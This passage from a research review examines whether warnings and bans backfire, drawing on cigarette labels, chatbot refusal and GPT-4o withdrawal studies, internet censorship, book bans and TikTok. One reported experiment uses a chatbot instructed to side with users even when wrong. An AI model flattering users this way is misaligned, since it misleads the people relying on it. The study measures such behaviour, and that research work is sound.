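$$0.40 \times 0.41 \approx +0.16$$

Reactance therefore cancelled about a quarter of what the unpleasant feelings added. The second link in each chain is a correlation, because the researchers could randomise the labels but not the smokers' feelings about them. Smokers who don't intend to quit may find warnings more annoying for that reason, in which case even the −0.04 overstates reactance's effect.

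An earlier meta-analysis, *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015), pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 participants. Compared with text warnings, pictures increased reactance by 0.50 standard deviations and intentions to quit smoking by 0.54. Measuring reactance alone would have made the pictures seem counterproductive. However, results varied widely between experiments, and all but one experiment questioned people immediately after they saw the warnings, which they usually saw only once and often on a screen.

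Reactance seems to lower people's opinion of a warning, but it doesn't necessarily make smokers less likely to quit. Hall, Sheeran and colleagues (2016) found that smokers who felt angry or manipulated rated pictorial warnings as less able to motivate quitting. Cho, Thrasher and colleagues (2016), in *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?*, surveyed 4,072 smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States every four months. Smokers who were angrier at the warnings were more likely to avoid looking at them, but also slightly more likely to try to quit in the following months. Each extra point on a seven-point anger scale was associated with about 3% higher odds of trying to quit, and the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether smokers had avoided the warnings or skipped cigarettes because of them. Cho and colleagues suggest that anger at a warning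 may be a sign of worry about smoking. The study was observational, so it cannot show that making smokers angry helps them quit, but it is evidence against the assumption that an angry reaction to a warning means more use.

The effect on quitting is less certain. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a three-month randomised trial with daily smokers who were not ready to quit. Graphic warnings made them think more about quitting but changed neither how many quit nor how much they smoked. Perhaps warnings persuade smokers who are already considering quitting, but this trial left them out. *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures* (Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment, in which 100 young waterpipe smokers had one session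 with warnings on the pipe and one without. The warnings reduced smoking behaviour and exposure to toxic substances. These results range from no change in use to a modest fall, and none of the three experiments that measured behaviour found that warnings made people smoke more.

All three studies enrolled people who already smoked, so they could show whether warnings led users to stop, but not whether they led non-users to start. Noar and colleagues did pool four results on intentions not to start smoking, and found that picture warnings strengthened those intentions. The size of that effect is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.15 to 3.49 standard deviations, but its direction is the opposite of a forbidden-fruit effect.

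### Certainty and time

Reactance to a rule also seems to depend on whether people see the rule as settled. Two lines of research support this, each with a different explanation.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons studied how people respond to restrictions that are certain or uncertain to take effect. In one of their two studies, described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some then read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the change would definitely happen. Others read that it would probably happen but that officials might still vote it down. Compared with a control group, participants who were told the change was certain supported the lower limits more, while those told it might be voted down supported them less. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* reports the same reversal in both studies,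 in how people viewed the rule and in how much they valued the freedom it restricted. The proposed explanation is that people come to accept what they cannot change.

In *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) found greater reactance before a rule took effect than after, both in survey data on 49,674 people and in six preregistered experiments on another 4,629. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in several European countries, seat-belt laws in the United States and speed limits in the Netherlands. In the experiments, British and German participants gave their views on measures such as a vaccine mandate or a tax on meat. Half believed the measure was about to start, and half believed it had been in force for a year (Technical University of Munich, *Why people reject new rules*, 2025).

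Granulo and colleagues attribute the change to a shift in attention. Before a rule starts, people think about what they personally will lose, such as a habit or a convenience. Once it is in force, they think less about those losses and see the benefits to society more easily. Two results support this account. Participants who thought a rule was already in force were less preoccupied with their own losses, which statistically explained part of the fall in reactance. People also objected less to a rule that had not yet started when the researchers stressed its benefits to society.

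If a ban is certain but still a month away, Laurin and colleagues' explanation predicts that people should already be starting to accept it, while the explanation based on attention to personal losses predicts that they should resent it until it starts. Both findings can be true, since most people probably treat a planned rule as one that politicians might still drop. Granulo and colleagues' result has stronger support because it recurred across several experiments and many kinds of rule, though it comes from a single team. The surveys alone would be less convincing, since governments may wait to pass a smoking ban until opinion is already moving in its favour.

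It is less clear how quickly resistance fades. Mazis found signs of reactance in Miami about two months after the detergent ban began, whereas participants in the German and British experiments imagined a year-old rule. Resistance may fade more slowly when a rule's benefits are hard to notice. Office workers can smell the difference a smoking ban makes, but they would have trouble noticing that a ban on DeepSeek had protected anyone's data.

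People who resent a rule less do not necessarily obey it more. These studies measured what people thought of a restriction and of the freedom it removed, and a person may stop resenting a ban because they have found a way around it. People can also be certain that a rule will take effect without being certain that it will work. Everyone in a country may know, for example, that a block on a chatbot starts on Monday and that people will get round it. Laurin and colleagues varied how certain it was that a rule would take effect, and it is an open question whether people rationalise a ban that is legally final but easy to evade.

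Anger at a rule can also affect behaviour that the rule does not cover. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) found that reactance to mandatory COVID-19 vaccination in Germany and the United States could weaken people's intentions to have a flu vaccine and to follow other precautions against COVID-19. An employer who bans chatbots might similarly find staff less willing to follow its other rules about data, even if few of them defy the ban. Staff who are less willing might still follow those rules, so their behaviour would need to be measured separately.

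### What carries over to AI tools

The finding most applicable to AI tools is that reactance can rise while use falls. Angry posts about a chatbot ban are therefore poor evidence that the ban is failing, just as smokers' annoyance was poor evidence that pictorial warnings didn't work.

The size of any effect is much harder to carry over to AI tools. In the simple model of backfire described earlier, the outcome depends on how many users a restriction stops and how many non-users it recruits. The experiments on films and games measured attraction to products that people were free to use, so they could not measure the number stopped. The cigarette trials measured the number stopped but not the number recruited. No experiment here measured both for the same product, so none can show whether a ban on an AI tool would raise its total use.

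A rough calculation gives some idea of what it would take. Suppose that a ban stops half of the people who want to use a chatbot, whether they wanted it before the ban or only because of it. For total use to rise, the ban must more than double the number who want it. Suppose also that desire for the chatbot follows a bell curve and that everyone above some point on the curve uses it. If the ban increases everyone's desire by 0.4 standard deviations, the gap that Mazis found in opinions of detergent, this is the result:

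| Would use it without the ban | Want to use it after the ban | Use it despite the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.35% |
| 40% | 56% | 28% |

Again, the ban would backfire only for the obscure chatbot. Doubling demand for the popular one would take a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations, far more than the detergent study or the meta-analysis of media labels suggests. Even the result for the obscure chatbot rests on assumptions that favour defiance, namely that everybody hears about the ban and that a higher opinion of the chatbot leads directly to use.

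The stakes in these experiments were also small. Choosing an invented film has no consequences, and washing powder matters little to most people. Someone who relies on a chatbot to do her job has more to lose from a ban, which should increase reactance, but she may also have more to lose by breaking it. Schumpe and Leander proposed that stressing the harm of a behaviour deters casual users but attracts committed ones, and a pilot study by Schumpe lends some support to this idea. If it holds for AI tools, a warning could reduce the number of users while increasing the time the heaviest users spend on them.

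Many of the experiments that found a forbidden-fruit effect tested students or children, and Bushman and Cantor's meta-analysis found that the effect peaks at around age 22, close to the age of many college students. The results may therefore be a fair guide to a university's ban on chatbots, but they probably overstate the effect on a middle-aged workforce.

Most participants also made a single choice, minutes after seeing a label. Using an AI tool is a habit that people keep up or drop over months, and the film and game experiments give no evidence about such habits.

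Finally, apart from the women in Miami, hardly anyone in these studies faced a real barrier. A pupil who finds a game more attractive because of its age label only has to give it a higher score. The label experiments are therefore most relevant to official advice, such as South Korea's warning about DeepSeek. For a nationwide block, they measure only the temptation to use a tool and not the effort needed to get around the block.

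## Studies of how users respond when an AI system refuses or is withdrawn

When a chatbot refuses a request or a favourite model is withdrawn, the user goes without something, unlike a person rating a labelled film. Researchers have mostly studied how people feel about these refusals and withdrawals, and have seldom recorded what people use afterwards.

### Refusals, true answers and false ones

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how 599 American adults, most of whom used AI tools at least a few times a week, reacted to refusals. Each participant read 18 general questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and clicked a button to reveal an AI system's response to each. The researchers had prepared the responses in advance. Some were true, some were hallucinations (plausible but false answers), and some were refusals, in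 which the system said it was unable to answer.

There were five groups. One saw no refusals, two saw two refusals each, and two saw four. At each level, one group got bare refusals and the other got refusals with a reason: the system had found too little relevant information, or the information conflicted. The other responses were half true and half false. These are the average satisfaction scores, out of 5:

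| | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw refusals, participants were more satisfied with false answers than with no answer. They rated the false answers as less accurate, at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 3.9 for true ones. But a score of 3.1 suggests only doubt, so this does not show that people want answers they know to be false. Participants also never chose between a false answer and a refusal, because each saw only one response to each question.

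When refusals were rare, explaining them raised satisfaction clearly, but with four refusals the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but cannot make up for frequent ones. Repetition may have contributed to the weaker effect, because participants who saw four explained refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice.

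At the end, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including whether they intended to use it in future. Although they had given refusals low scores, the combined rating did not differ detectably between the five groups. People with a strong dislike of uncertainty, however, rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points higher than those that sometimes did. Participants did not think the system's answers were more accurate when it declined some questions.

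### Why dissatisfaction is not defiance

People who rate a refusal 1.23 out of 5 dislike getting no answer, which is to be expected with or without reactance. Defiant adoption would require the refusal itself to increase their use of the system. Dissatisfaction also gives them a reason to try a rival system (displacement), try to get round the refusal (circumvention) or give up. Repeated attempts could increase the number of messages they send, which would look like defiance in a usage log although they only wanted the original answer.

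The refusals in this experiment were also a poor test of reactance. The system gave inability as its reason for not answering, and no one had forbidden it to answer. The participants had not chosen the questions, so they may not have cared about the answers. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Pasch that found users gave substantially worse evaluations to refusals on ethical grounds. Such refusals are closer to a prohibition, but poor evaluations are evidence only of dissatisfaction.

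A better test would compare a refusal based on a rule with an error message that withholds the same answer, since both would disappoint people. If people who were refused then looked harder for the answer, or returned to the system more often, than people who saw the error, that would be evidence that the prohibition itself had increased demand.

### When writers accept a refusal

People sometimes welcome a refusal. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked 22 creative writers to bring three requests from their own work, one each for planning, drafting and revising. The researchers had instructed a chatbot to refuse, and it turned down each request in several styles, from apologetic to insulting, giving reasons and suggesting activities that did not involve AI. Each writer read at least 18 refusals and discussed them with a researcher.

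Qin and colleagues counted a writer as accepting a refusal if it made them willing to think about when to use AI and when not to. Wanting to ignore or bypass the refusal, for example by using a different AI system, counted as not accepting it. They treated acceptance as a matter of degree. Writers accepted refusals more readily for work they considered creative, such as inventing a plot, than for technical jobs such as checking facts or grammar. The effect of timing varied between writers. One feared giving up if a refusal came at the start, when ideas were unclear, while another found refusals merely disruptive once the ideas were clear. Writers generally wanted both a reason and an alternative, and a reason was most effective when it matched their existing beliefs about good writing. Those who valued self-reliance, for instance, accepted refusals presented as a way to help them develop.

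Some writers found the insulting refusals motivating. One said such a refusal could make them want to "take up the challenge". This resembles defiance, but it would probably reduce AI use, because the obvious way to prove the chatbot wrong is to write the passage without it.

These findings suggest that writers are most likely to turn to another system after a refusal when they want help with a technical chore, especially since one writer thought an ordinary search engine could do some of that work. Qin and colleagues did not count how many would have switched. The writers also knew that the refusals were part of a study, so they might have been more patient than a writer with a deadline.

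### The protest over GPT-4o

On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Many users protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 public English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them.

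Two researchers read every post and coded it for ten themes. About 13% of posts expressed dependence on GPT-4o as a tool, often for work, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Both figures include the 6% of posts that expressed both. One user complained that losing the model without notice had harmed a creative business, and another mourned a "digital friend".

Lai then tested whether anger at losing a choice was distinct from attachment to the model. Lai used lists of words and phrases to grade how strongly each post described a loss of choice, from no mention to language of force, such as "forced" or "dictated". Lai used other lists to identify claims about rights, with words such as "democracy" and "consent", and expressions of grief or friendship, such as "goodbye" and "soul".

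| Language about lost choice | Posts | Claimed rights | Expressed grief or attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only a sudden change | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit loss of choice | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Force or imposition | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that described the change as forced were more than three times as likely as other posts to claim rights, but no more likely to express grief. Lai reads this as consistent with reactance because people demanded a say when they felt that the company had imposed the change, whereas attachment alone led them to mourn.

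These numbers are small. Of the 31 posts about force, 16 claimed rights, about 11 more than if they had done so at the same rate as the other posts. Some of the difference may also come from overlap between the word lists. A post containing "removed without consent" could count as language of force and, because of the word "consent", as rights language. The lists also found only about a tenth of the posts in which human readers saw some loss of choice. Lai treats the jump as suggestive and makes no causal claim.

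If the distinction holds up, it helps identify who might adopt a product in defiance of its withdrawal. Attachment to GPT-4o could motivate only people who already used it. A user who had rarely chosen the model might still resent losing the option, and might start using it once it returned. But Lai studied posts, not use, so the data cannot show whether this happened. They also can't show that the withdrawal made existing users want GPT-4o more, since many had evidently valued it highly before.

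Few of the posts described moving to another company's chatbot. Lai attributes this to users seeing their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model. But people who had left had little reason to keep posting under #Keep4o, so the posts don't reliably show how many switched.

### Warnings about AI and requests not to use it

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to an official warning. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Participants were randomly assigned to see no banner above the chat, a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

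The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The two warnings slightly lowered people's stated likelihood of using the chatbot again, by 0.15 standard deviations for the milder warning and 0.11 for the harsher one. With a drop of 0.15, the average person who saw the warning would be at about the 44th percentile of those who saw no banner. There was no sign of a forbidden-fruit effect. Like the cigarette trials, though, the experiment included only existing users, so it could not show whether warnings attract new ones. Stated intentions may also be a weak guide to behavior, since the warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on whether they thought they were in the right.

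In an older experiment, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) paid 720 online workers in July 2023 to summarise medical abstracts. They randomly divided the workers into three groups. They asked one group directly not to use AI, hinted at this to another by asking for a summary in their own words, and gave the third neither instruction. The researchers also made AI harder to use for some workers in each group. They then used a program trained to recognise AI-written summaries to estimate how many workers had actually used AI.

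Across difficulty levels, estimated AI use averaged 24% without an instruction and 19% after a direct request. The hint made little difference. Use fell most, from 28% to 16%, when the researchers combined a direct request with a practical obstacle. These results give no evidence that the request tempted people to use AI.

The request looked more effective in the workers' own accounts than in the program's estimates. Among workers who faced no practical obstacle, the share who admitted using AI fell from 15.8% to 3.0% with a direct request, while the program's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. With about 80 workers in each group, these figures are rough, but they suggest that some people hid their use instead of stopping, a possibility Veselovsky and colleagues also raise. The request covered only one paid task, and the researchers didn't record whether the workers used AI more at home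 that evening.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have told people that a particular AI system was banned or dangerous and then measured how much they wanted it or used it. Some experiments come close. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a laboratory study in which some students could use AI and others could not, with proctors watching for violations, but the study was about learning. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), participants wrote with an AI assistant after a warning that a detection tool would analyse their text. The author avoided an alarming red banner because it might have provoked reactance, the effect that a study of defiant adoption would need to measure.

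The missing experiment would randomly assign people to four groups. One would receive nothing, another would read a neutral description of an AI tool, a third would read the same description with an official warning, and the last would read it with news of a ban. Comparing the neutral description with nothing would measure the effect of hearing about the tool. Comparing the warning and the ban with the neutral description would measure the added effect of each.

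The researchers could do this without deception by recruiting people in a country where DeepSeek is legal and telling them about South Korea's warning or Italy's ban. They should repeat the test with an obscure tool, for which the simple model of backfire described earlier predicts a different result. Before the experiment, they would ask participants whether they knew and used the tool. Afterwards, they would measure anger at the restriction and beliefs about the tool's capability, to distinguish reactance from inference. With the participants' consent, they would then record actual use of the tool and its rivals for at least three months.

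Such a study would have to be large, because a ban on an obscure tool can backfire by recruiting as few as 0.5% of non-users. Suppose that 1% of the group with the neutral description use the tool and 1.5% of the group with news of the ban do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.01\times0.99+0.015\times0.985)}{(0.015-0.01)^2}\approx 7{,}700$$

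people, or roughly 31,000 in all. Nahar and colleagues had about 120 in each group, which was enough for satisfaction scores but would be far too few here.

Participants in this experiment could still use the tool freely, so it would measure how many people are attracted or deterred by news of a ban, but not how many a real ban stops. Measuring that would require taking access away at random. A large employer could ban the tool in some departments and delay the ban in others, then compare total use, including use on personal devices by staff who agreed to share that data. It should randomize by department rather than by person, because colleagues who share an office would soon hear about each other's rules.

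## Natural experiments from internet censorship and book bans

Governments have blocked websites and school boards have banned books abruptly enough for researchers to compare people's behavior before and after. Unlike most of the experiments on labels, these studies involve real barriers and measure what people did rather than what they said they wanted.

### China's block of Instagram

On 29 September 2014, three days after protests over Hong Kong's electoral system began, China blocked Instagram, reportedly because it feared that pictures of police using tear gas would reach the mainland. Until then, the app had been freely available there and ranked among the country's 100 most downloaded iPhone apps. Twitter had been behind the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, since 2009, and few people on the mainland used it. By a rough estimate, Hong Kong, where Twitter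 was open, had 65 times as many daily Twitter posters per internet user as the mainland.

Two political scientists treated the Instagram block as a natural experiment. They collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October 2014 that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, anyone still posting from the mainland had to be using an evasion tool. The number of different people posting in the sample fell from an average of 6,368 a day to 3,376, so about 53% carried on. The political scientists estimated that 8 to 16 million people across the country had evaded the block, though this figure rests on several guesses.

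People who tag their location are not typical users, and some may have kept using Instagram but stopped tagging their posts once a tag revealed they were evading the block. That would make the block look more effective than it was. Users who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, which suggests they stayed out of habit.

Many of them seem to have acquired evasion tools for this purpose. The day before the block, none of China's ten most downloaded free productivity apps for the iPhone were evasion tools. On the day of the block, four were, and one of them had climbed from 1,229th among all iPhone apps to sixth.

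The same tools also gave users access to every other site the firewall blocked. Twitter sign-ups on the mainland jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block. The Hong Kong protests are a less likely cause, because Twitter use on the mainland had not risen noticeably in their first two days, and there was no similar jump in Hong Kong itself.

The political scientists called this a gateway effect. People who lose a service they use every day get a tool to keep using it, and the tool also gives them access to material that the government blocked long ago. They need not be angry about censorship or even interested in politics. Instagram use nearly halved after the block, whereas it should have risen if anger or curiosity had been the main cause. The newcomers to Twitter also differed from its existing mainland users. Eighty per cent of the newcomers had set their accounts to Chinese, compared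 with 39% of existing users, and nearly 80% of the first accounts the newcomers followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes.

Some people who joined Twitter after China blocked Instagram did encounter politics. Only 1% of the newcomers' first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3% for established users, but by their second day the newcomers mentioned it about as often. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China blocked, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, had about 160,000 extra views on the day Instagram went down, though this count includes readers outside China. Among the Twitter users who discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo's death in 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the Instagram block as in a normal week of early 2014. That increase came from the number of sign-ups, which had been about six times the usual level,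 since each newcomer was only roughly half as likely as an ordinary new user to join the discussion.

Some of the new Twitter accounts may have come from people who wanted a replacement for Instagram, not from people who kept Instagram and then explored. One newcomer explained that Instagram was gone and they wanted something else to use. That is displacement, although Twitter was also blocked. The data cannot separate the two groups.

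The block therefore cut use of Instagram and widened access to other services. The cut probably affected more people. By the same rough scaling, Instagram lost about half a million daily posters on the mainland, while Twitter had only about 160,000 there before the block. Even if Twitter's number had doubled, fewer people would have been posting on the two services combined. But a censor may care much more about a new reader of dissident news than about the loss of someone who posted holiday photos. Similarly, if a country blocked a popular chatbot, its users might acquire tools that also gave them access to more dangerous AI systems, and a count of the chatbot's users would not show this.

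China made evasion tools harder to use over the following months, possibly in response. A gateway that one restriction opens may not stay open.

### Blocks that work although people can evade them

Ukraine's ban on VKontakte, a Russian counterpart of Facebook, seems at first sight to have been even easier to evade. In May 2017, during the war with Russian-backed separatists, the government made internet providers block the site to curb Russian propaganda and surveillance, but evading the block remained legal. In *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, Golovchenko (2022) compared users in Crimea, where the ban did not apply, with users up to 50 kilometres north of the Crimean border, where it did. Activity in the two groups had followed similar trends before the ban.

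At least 90% of the users under the ban were still logging on a month or more later, but they posted far less, according to Golovchenko's account on The Journal of Politics blog (2021). He argues that the ban worked by making the site slightly harder to reach. Getting around the ban added only a few seconds to each login, but that was apparently enough to make people visit less or go elsewhere.

The ban reduced posting by users with strong ties to Russia at least as much as by everyone else, even though it may have angered some of them. This fits poorly with theories of defiance, because these users had the most political reason to resist a ban on a Russian network by a government at war with Russian proxies.

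Many people moved to Facebook. DFRLab's *VK Vanishing in Ukraine?* cites an estimate by the Ukrainian research group Watcher that VKontakte lost 3.7 million Ukrainian users in the two weeks after the ban was announced, while Facebook gained 2.2 million. These figures understate the shift to Facebook if many people already had accounts on both sites and just spent more time on Facebook.

Over a longer period, Ukrainian analysts working for NATO's strategic communications centre examined more than 300,000 VKontakte profiles. Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019) reports that the number of active users fell by about two thirds, and that those who remained became more closely connected, more radical and more anti-Ukrainian. This could be because moderate users left and committed ones stayed, although Golovchenko found no such pattern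 near Crimea. The findings may differ because he measured posting soon after the ban, or the remaining users may have influenced one another. Either way, a ban can greatly reduce an audience without reducing the harm in the same proportion.

Easier access does not necessarily increase use either. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) describes a field experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. Chen and Yang gave a randomly chosen group free tools to evade censorship for 18 months and left the rest under ordinary censorship. For four months, they also encouraged some of the students with tools to visit Western news sites that China blocked. They could observe which foreign sites the students with tools visited.

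Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Students who also received the encouragement started reading it and continued after the encouragement ended. The reading changed what they knew and believed, and some of what they planned to do, but they passed on little of what they learned to other students. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, Yang concludes that censorship depends on demand for information as well as supply.

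These students did not go straight to the blocked news sites, which suggests that forbidden things are not generally attractive. They may have felt little reactance because China had blocked many of these sites for years, so they had no recent freedom to lose. The result also helps explain the Instagram case. Most of the newcomers to Twitter followed pop stars, but there were so many newcomers that the small share who read about politics noticeably raised political reading.

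### Book bans in the United States

Library records provide better evidence that a ban can increase demand for what it restricts. Since 2021, American school districts and public libraries have removed many books, often ones about race, gender or sexuality. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) analysed library loans in 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022. It focused on the 25 most frequently banned titles and compared their loans with those of 349 similarly popular books on other subjects, from four months before each title's first ban to six months after.

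Loans of the 25 banned titles rose by about 12% relative to the comparison books. A surge of interest in race and gender could have produced the same pattern, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also compared the banned titles with unbanned books in the same subject categories and got nearly the same estimate.

The increase did not extend to most banned books. The full list had 468 titles, and for the 443 outside the top 25 the estimated effect was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. Even within the top 25, the increase was confined to some of the books:

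| Titles among the 25 most banned | Estimated change in loans |
|---|---|
| Authors with fewer earlier books | +25% |
| Authors with more earlier books | About zero |
| Widely seen on Twitter after the ban | +25% |
| Little seen on Twitter | About zero |

The attention effect predicts this pattern, which closely resembles Berger and colleagues' finding that bad reviews helped unknown novelists and hurt famous ones. Loans also rose by 11.2% in states without bans, where nobody had lost access. In Seattle, children borrowed the banned titles roughly a fifth more often after bans elsewhere, and most of the increase came from children who had not recently borrowed books about race or gender identity.

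The study's largest gap is that it cannot show whether pupils in a district that removed a book read it less, because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues had totals for each state, not for each library. Each ban covered a single district or library system and left the book available nearly everywhere else. In terms of the simple model of backfire, the ban stopped very few readers and made millions aware of the book.

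A wider ban could have the opposite result. Suppose that a ban reaches a share *s* of a book's readers and stops them all, while reading everywhere else rises by 11.2%, as it did in the states without bans. Total reading falls if

$$1.112\,(1-s) < 1, \quad \text{that is, if } s > 0.10$$

On these assumptions, a ban that reached more than about a tenth of readers would reduce reading overall. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues likewise caution that their results do not apply to a national ban. The closest AI counterpart to the bans they studied is a ban by one agency or school district on a little-known tool that everyone else can still use.

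### From TikTok to RedNote

A US law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok by 19 January 2025 or see it banned on national security grounds. In the week before the deadline, many Americans responded by joining RedNote, a Chinese social network little known outside China. RedNote lacked a serviceable English interface, according to DFRLab's *What the TikTok ban and Xiaohongshu’s brief popularity reveal about US-China relations* (2025).

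RedNote had about 300,000 daily users in the United States a week before the surge and 3.4 million on Monday 13 January, according to Similarweb estimates in Paul's *Chinese app RedNote gained millions of US users this week*. TikTok lost about 1.8 million daily users over the week, a fall of only 2.1%, to 82.2 million. RedNote gained 3.1 million, so many of the newcomers must still have been using TikTok. The surge put RedNote at the top of the download charts, but its gain was less than 4% of TikTok's daily audience, so the vast majority of TikTok users did not join it.

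Yang, Dong and Foucault Welles (2026), in *Refugee, tourist, or colonizer*, analysed 349 posts and interpreted the move from TikTok to RedNote as deliberate political resistance. An established American app would have been a more convenient replacement, so choosing another Chinese app, and one in Chinese, looks like a rejection of the government's reasons for banning TikTok. But people who publicly call themselves "TikTok refugees" are more likely to be protesting than people who quietly install an app, and others may have joined out of curiosity once RedNote was in the news.

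The ban barely took effect. *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)* (Tomé, 2025) records that TikTok went offline on 19 January and began to return after 14 hours. President Trump then postponed enforcement. RedNote's US daily users soon fell to about half their peak (*Xiaohongshu's US user base plummets amid TikTok ban suspension*, TechNode, 2025). *Rednote fades as TikTok doubles downloads on return to iPhones* (The Star, 2025) reports that after Apple and Google restored TikTok to their app stores in mid-February, RedNote downloads fell by 91% in five days. RedNote still had about a quarter more daily users than before TikTok's removal.

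Feng, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Refugees of the Digital Space*, followed 1,299 American users identified by phrases such as "TikTok refugee". These users published 2,106 posts on 19 January and 64 on 4 April, a fall of 97%, and most of them became inactive. A quick decline is consistent with a protest, but also with people needing a refuge only until TikTok returned. More of them might have stayed if TikTok had remained unavailable.

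Lawmakers who worried about Americans' data on TikTok, a Chinese-owned app, briefly drove about three million people a day to another one, RedNote. This was not strictly a backfire, because RedNote was not restricted, but it is a risk that a count of TikTok users would miss. A government that banned one Chinese chatbot on the same grounds might see some of its users deliberately choose another Chinese chatbot.

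### Age checks on pornography sites

The American age-verification laws had no such burst of enthusiasm, and they allow a much more exact account of where restricted use went. The earlier figures from Brown and colleagues covered all the top adult sites, half of whose traffic the laws never touched. For the sites that did restrict access, Brown and colleagues divided the original viewing time like this:

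| | Minutes per device per week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 2.39 | 100% |
| Continued through circumvention | 1.41 | 59% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 0.49 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Circumvention is an inference here, because the panel records visits made with or without an evasion tool but does not record the tool itself. Some visitors might only have seen Pornhub's notice that it had closed in their state. Brown and colleagues think this accounts for little of the remaining time on the site, partly because such visits should have dwindled as people learned of the closure, but the time held steady.

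The effects settled within about a week and then changed little over the two months studied. Almost all the displaced time went to the two largest sites that ignored the law. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to the more than 200,000 smaller sites in their data, which somewhat eases the concern that restricting mainstream services will send people to obscure and worse ones.

Time spent on Pornhub alone fell by 54%, close to the fall in searches that Lang and colleagues found. The rise they found in VPN searches was a sign of interest in evasion, but it gave little indication that more than half of the restricted viewing had continued.

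Adults often evaded the restriction, but their total time on adult sites still fell, by about 8% overall and by no more than 15% in any group that Brown and colleagues examined. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them evaded the restriction. The panel excludes minors, whom the laws were meant to protect, so the fall among teenagers could be larger or smaller.

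### What seems to decide the outcome

Prior obscurity is the best-supported explanation for why some bans raise use, because it made a difference within a single study. The same kind of ban increased loans of books by less experienced authors but had no effect on loans for established ones. Instagram, VKontakte and Pornhub were all popular before they were restricted, and use of all three fell. Golovchenko likewise argues that a ban is more likely to work if the public already knows the banned service well.

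Habit seems to determine who evades a restriction more than whether the restriction attracts new users. Instagram's most engaged users were the ones who stayed. The students in Beijing had no habit of reading foreign news, and they did not form one when given free access, but they did after four months of encouragement. Restricting a tool that people already use every day should therefore lead to a lot of circumvention, and much less if the restriction comes before they form the habit.

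A good substitute ought to make evasion unnecessary, and the political scientists who studied Instagram thought its lack of a clear Chinese equivalent helped explain why so many people evaded the block. But with adult sites, close substitutes were free and one click away, yet nearly three times as much viewing time continued through circumvention as moved to them. Substitutes may matter less when evasion is easy. They can also serve or defeat the purpose of a restriction. Ukraine wanted people to move to Facebook, while American lawmakers presumably did not want them to move to RedNote.

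Sudden blocks interrupt people in the middle of conversations and projects, which gives them an immediate reason to find a way around the block. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it in 2014, perhaps to wean users off it, but nobody has measured what an overnight block would have done. Ukraine's ban took most users by surprise and still cut activity sharply. Suddenness probably increases circumvention and the gateway effect, but not necessarily use of the blocked service. The long notice before the TikTok ban had a different drawback, since it gave people time to organise a protest.

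Political meaning is the hardest condition to judge. Loans of banned books rose in states that had voted for Joe Biden and in those that had voted for Donald Trump, though in the Trump states the rise was clear only where there had been local bans. In Ukraine, political loyalty made no detectable difference to how people responded. Politics may matter mainly because it generates news coverage and gives people a reason to make a public gesture, such as joining RedNote, though few of them keep it up. Convenience seems to matter more for long-term use.

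All of these people also faced little risk of punishment. China did not punish ordinary users for evading the firewall at the time, Ukraine allowed evasion, and the American laws penalised websites, not their visitors.

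## Consumption records from alcohol and drug prohibition

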